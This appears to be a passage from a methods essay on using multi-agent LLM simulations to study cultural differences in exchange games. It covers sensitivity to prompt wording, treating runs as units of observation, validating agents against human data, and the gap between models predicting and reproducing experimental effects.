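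The researchers also changed how they framed the game and how they laid out the agents' memory. The table gives the largest change in cooperation, in percentage points, that each kind of rewriting produced:

| | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the persona | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Framing of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
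| Format of the memory | 6.2 | 2.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

Making a persona more descriptive almost inevitably adds some meaning, so part of the 75-point drop may be a reasonable response to a different text. But translation has the same problem, and few of the differences between languages in the earlier experiments were nearly that large.

The trading society can include rewordings without adding runs. The researcher writes five versions of the Greek prompt and runs each four times, instead of running one version 20 times, and does the same in English and Danish. If results differ as much among the five Greek versions as between Greek and English, the researcher has found an effect of wording. The profiles also need several versions, preferably each by a different writer, since two people who know Athens well would describe its students differently.

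### Changes that should do nothing

Some changes to the simulation should not affect trade in any culture. One is to make single units, pairs and full sets worth 10, 40 and 90 points instead of 1, 4 and 9, much as Han and colleagues rescaled penalties. Another is to swap the labels of the three resources. If either change alters trade by 15%, a 10% difference between the Boston and Athens profiles isn't worth explaining.

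Ye and colleagues build a checklist, the Social Simulation Audit Card, around a similar distinction. Researchers first state their claim, then sort possible changes by whether they are relevant to it. A result that shifts with a relevant change has a limited scope, while one that shifts a lot with an irrelevant change depends on the implementation. This sorting is harder for culture than for most subjects. Politeness could be part of what the researcher wants to study, for example, so the choice between the formal and informal "you" in a Greek prompt may be more than a detail of wording. Researchers should therefore decide which changes are irrelevant before they see any results.

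### Removing the instructions about reciprocity

The original prompts included instructions on how to treat a partner who broke a promise, so all 27 conditions would contain the same approach to reciprocity. An Athenian profile could hardly change how an agent responds to betrayal if the next paragraph specified the response. The new prompts should keep the rules of the game but drop all advice about when to trust, favour or punish a partner.

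The old prompts are still worth running in the three conditions where both languages and the profile match. Those 60 runs would show how much of the original result came from the advice.

A neutral prompt can still reveal what an experiment is testing. For *The PIMMUR Principles*, researchers showed six recent models the instructions from hundreds of simulations and asked what each simulation was testing. The models were right 65.2% of the time, compared with 50.8% for older models in a smaller pilot. At least half of the models recognised each ultimatum and dictator game for which there was enough information. But about half of the negotiation studies went unrecognised, which is a point in favour of using a trading game.

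The researcher should ask this question in all three prompt languages. If a model recognises a social exchange experiment in English but not in Danish, its English-speaking agents may be reproducing the behaviour textbooks describe, while its Danish-speaking agents are simply trading.

### Other models and mixed groups

The same reformatting changed cooperation by 78 points in Claude and 8 in DeepSeek, so testing one model can't show whether a cultural profile works in general. The design needs at least three models from different companies.

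The simulation also needs agents that play each other. Ye and colleagues compared pairs of agents with single agents that faced fixed programs such as tit-for-tat. For GPT-5.2, switching from the plain to the descriptive persona changed cooperation by an average of 27 points against the programs and by 75 against another agent. Claude and Gemini also reacted more strongly in pairs, but DeepSeek reacted less. Testing one agent at a time therefore does not reliably predict how much a profile will change a whole society.

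If all three traders have the Athens profile and trade very little, each of them may be cautious, or one cautious agent may have discouraged the others from trading. Mixed groups help to separate these explanations, because the researcher can see how an Athens agent treats two Boston agents and how they treat it. Three profiles give ten possible groups of three traders, seven of them mixed, so running each mixed group 20 times in English adds 140 runs. Fieldwork in Ecuador did something similar with people by pairing Achuar and Quichua players at random.

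Rescaling the points in the three matched conditions adds 60 runs, bringing the total to 800 per model and 2,400 for three models. The full set would have cost $84,000 at the original price. It should now cost between $800 and $4,400, if the models don't use too many reasoning tokens.

### What counts as one observation

Twenty runs of a ten-round game with three agents produce 600 decisions about what to hand over. Decisions within a run affect one another because the agents react to each other, so they can't be treated as 600 independent observations. For example, one betrayal in round two can damage cooperation among all three agents for the remaining eight rounds.

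Suppose agents keep their promises 60% of the time in one condition and 50% in another. If all 600 decisions in each condition were independent, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.6 × 0.4/600 + 0.5 × 0.5/600), or 2.9 percentage points. The 10-point gap would be 3.5 standard errors, which would usually be considered strong evidence of a difference. But suppose each group settles into a habit in the first round, so that its members either always keep their promises or never do. Each condition then has only 20 independent observations, one per group. This raises the standard error to 15.7 points, so the same gap is only 0.6 standard errors and can't be distinguished from chance.

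Real groups fall between these extremes. The simplest safe method is to calculate one figure for each run, such as the share of promises kept, and compare 20 figures with 20 figures. Ye and colleagues do this, and so does *Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026), which counts a whole group or network as one experimental unit.

In *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs*, Sreedhar, Cai and colleagues (2025) ran five four-player public goods games in which agents could learn each other's contributions and five in which they couldn't. Their p-value of 0.016 is what a test on 40 independent players would give. But there were only ten groups, and players in half of them could respond to one another's contributions, so the 40 players were not all independent.

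More runs don't solve the other sampling problem, which is that every run comes from the same model. For example, after thousands of runs, replacing the Copenhagen profile with the Athens one might raise trade by 12% in one model and 6% in another, but lower it by 3% in a third. The average is a 5% increase, with a standard error of 4.4 points, and more runs of these three models won't reduce that error. The standard error also treats the three as a random sample of models, and it can't be used to generalise to Athenians, because no Athenians were sampled.

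Giving each agent a different personality doesn't make the runs a sample of people either. Zheng and colleagues drew their agents' personality scores, ages and education levels from 2,185 real survey respondents, but drawing a different set of respondents made no detectable difference to the results. The researchers suggest that the pool may have been too uniform, that the models may not respond much to these characteristics, or both.

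### Comparing the agents with people

The tests so far show whether a profile has a consistent effect on agents. To find out whether that effect resembles how Athenians behave, the researcher needs data from Athenians playing by the same rules.

Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025), in *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, propose first looking for the simplest agent that reproduces known human results, then using it to predict results that nobody has collected. In one of their tests, a bystander sees someone keep all of a $10 stake and can pay $2 to reduce that person's money by $6. Another player then decides how much to trust the bystander in a trust game. People place more trust in bystanders who punished than in those who didn't.

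GPT-4o agents without personas punished every time. Once they had personas and a prompt to think about what kind of person their partner was, their behaviour matched people's in direction:

| | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Share sent to punishers | 61.9% | 50.0% |
| Share sent to non-punishers | 45.5% | 41.0% |
| Effect of having punished (points) | 16.5 | 9.0 |
| Standard deviation, share sent to punishers | 37.4 | 12.8 |

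Cross and colleagues count an agent as validated if its effect is significant and in the same direction as the human effect. This agent passes by that standard, but its effect is little more than half the human size and the agents vary about a third as much as people. Matching the direction is too easy a test for a study of culture, because three profiles would fall in the same order as the three cities one time in six by chance. The researcher should also require the gaps between cities, and the differences between groups within each city, to be about as large as they are in the human data.

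The second set of experiments illustrates a different risk. The agent from the first test reproduced only three of six findings about gossip and exclusion in a public goods game. Cross and colleagues found that adding a prompt about emotions didn't help, but adding one about the best strategy for long-term earnings raised the number to five, by their figures. This is a reasonable way to build a model, but the data that guided the changes can't also test them independently. They did check that the new agent still passed the bystander test.

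The researchers then used the agents to make new predictions. Agents punished 64.8% of the time when others would know and 48.9% of the time when nobody would, and a discussion before each round raised contributions. The paper suggests that much of people's punishment is therefore not about reputation, but this is premature because, as the researchers point out, the predictions hadn't been tested on people.

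For the trading society, the first stage could use the public goods results from Boston, Copenhagen and Athens. These are old enough to be in any model's training text, so a match would be encouraging but not conclusive. The second stage would be the trading game, which students in those cities have presumably never played. Before they do, the researcher should publish the prompts, the exact model versions, a predicted range for each city and the rule for scoring the predictions, so nobody can adjust the Athens profile to fit the results.

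Human players cost less than advocates of simulation tend to assume. Wang and colleagues paid theirs $10 plus a sixth of a dollar per point. At that rate, a student who finished with 300 points would earn $60, and 20 groups of three in each city would cost $10,800 in payments, less than the 540 simulated runs would originally have cost. A study of that size could reliably detect only large differences, but it would measure them in people rather than in simulated agents.

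### Knowing an effect and reproducing it

A model may correctly predict how people behave in an experiment and still not behave that way when it takes part. Zheng and colleagues tested this in November 2026 with 30 classic social experiments. They described each experiment to a model and asked it to predict the direction of the result. They then had agents run the experiment, without telling them its purpose, and checked whether the result went in the same direction as in the human study. The score is the share of results in the right direction minus the share in the wrong one.

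GLM-5.3, the best of eight models, scored 0.847 when asked to predict outcomes and 0.453 when simulating them. All eight did worse at simulating. In one task, agents read a comment about library opening hours and could vote it up or down. The model correctly predicted that an initial upvote would attract more upvotes, but in the simulation every agent upvoted the comment regardless of the initial vote.

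Results for the tasks closest to social exchange were very uneven. The table pools all eight models:

| What changed | Right direction | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Players can punish in a public goods game | 90% | 0% |
| Buyers can see sellers' reputations in online trade | 90% | 10% |
| Players can gossip about and exclude others | 67.5% | 30% |
| Players can see how others have treated third parties | 40% | 55% |
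| Players can opt out of a group project | 10% | 90% |

The fourth row is the basic form of indirect reciprocity. Making reputations public raises helping among people, but among agents it lowered helping more often than it raised it. A cultural comparison of indirect reciprocity would first have to correct this mismatch.

The paper's explanation is that small errors build up as agents interact, which it calls a bias cascade. An example from its theoretical section shows how this could happen even if each agent looks perfect by itself. Two players each choose 0 or 1 at random in the first round. In the second round, the first player repeats their choice. The second player, who has seen that choice, copies it if human and picks the other number if simulated. In both versions each player chooses 1 half the time in each round, so a comparison of averages would find no difference. But in the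 second round the people always match and the agents never do. Similarly, agents with the right average contribution for Athens could still respond to each other quite differently from Athenians.

The evidence for the cascade itself is less direct. Tasks with more steps between the change and the outcome had worse results, but the researchers assigned the number of steps by hand, and tasks with many steps may be harder for other reasons. Some of the gap may also come from memorization, since a model trained on accounts of a classic experiment can output its result without being able to reproduce it.

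Wording also affected GLM-5.3's simulation score, which ranged from 0.220 to 0.593 depending on how the general instruction about the agents' role was written. Giving the agents the model's own prediction of the result raised the score only from 0.453 to 0.520, a difference that could be due to chance.

Before running the trading society simulation, the researcher should ask the model directly how students in the three cities will differ, and record the answer. If that answer is more accurate than 540 simulated runs, the simulation has added nothing as a forecast.

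Scoring agents by the direction of an effect can also mislead. Zheng and colleagues count a rise in contributions as the right response to punishment because contributions rose in the original study. In Athens, punishment did not raise contributions, so an agent that imitated Athenian students perfectly would have been marked wrong on this task.

### From one population to another

Errors in a simulation can do harm when someone acts on the results. Sreedhar and colleagues want simulations of the public goods game to inform policies that encourage cooperation. In their experiment, agents gave about 35% of their money when contributions were private and 60% when others could hear them, a rise of 25 points, compared with an average rise of 6 points in human experiments. They argue that a simulation is useful to a policymaker if it gets the direction of an effect right, even if it gets the size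 wrong.

Predicting the direction of an effect is sometimes enough, but most policies have drawbacks, so its size matters too. Suppose a town is considering whether to publish the names of people who pay into a local fund, and thinks the loss of privacy is worth it only if contributions rise by at least 10 points. Contributions rise in both the simulation and the human average, but only the simulated increase is large enough to justify publishing the names.

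The direction of an effect can also differ between populations, as it did for punishment in Boston and Athens. If agents validated on Boston students responded well to fines between neighbours, a council in Athens that relied on that result could pay for a scheme that provokes revenge. Sreedhar and colleagues acknowledge that most of the human evidence comes from WEIRD populations, and that a simulation should represent the people a policy is for.

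Another of their experiments shows how easily a researcher's expectations can get into a simulation. Agents leaving a supermarket mostly returned their shopping trolley, even when they had a child with them. The researchers had expected fewer returns, so they changed the prompt to make the child five months old, and returns fell. The change is sensible, and they openly discuss whether such fixes defeat the purpose of the simulation. But they knew roughly what shoppers in their own country do, whereas someone simulating an unfamiliar society would have only a stereotype to guide the changes.

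### Piloting and other modest uses

*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), an earlier paper by Ye and colleagues, argues that stronger claims need stronger checks, so exploration needs the least checking, evidence about mechanisms needs more, and policy guidance needs the most. Most researchers curious about exchange in different cultures could keep their claims mostly exploratory and still learn a good deal from agents.

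A pilot of the trading game would need perhaps ten runs in each language. It could show that agents misread the scoring, that the software rejects valid proposals, that the Greek instructions contradict themselves, or that the rules leave no way to propose giving in a circle. It could reveal these problems even if the agents did not behave like real people. A false alarm would take up an afternoon of the researcher's time.

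Agents can also suggest possibilities to look for. In a simulated classroom, Sreedhar and colleagues found that students proposed cheating most often when the teacher refused late work and the assignments were hard, provided they had a private room to talk in. A teacher could find this warning useful without believing the rate. The researchers recommend simulations as an extra tool for thinking, not as "a standalone representation of ground truth".

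Researchers shouldn't use a pilot with agents to decide how many people to recruit for a human study. In the bystander experiment, the agents' results would lead a researcher to expect an effect of 9 points with a standard deviation of about 14, and so to plan for 40 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With the actual human effect and standard deviation, the study would need 83 per group for the same chance.
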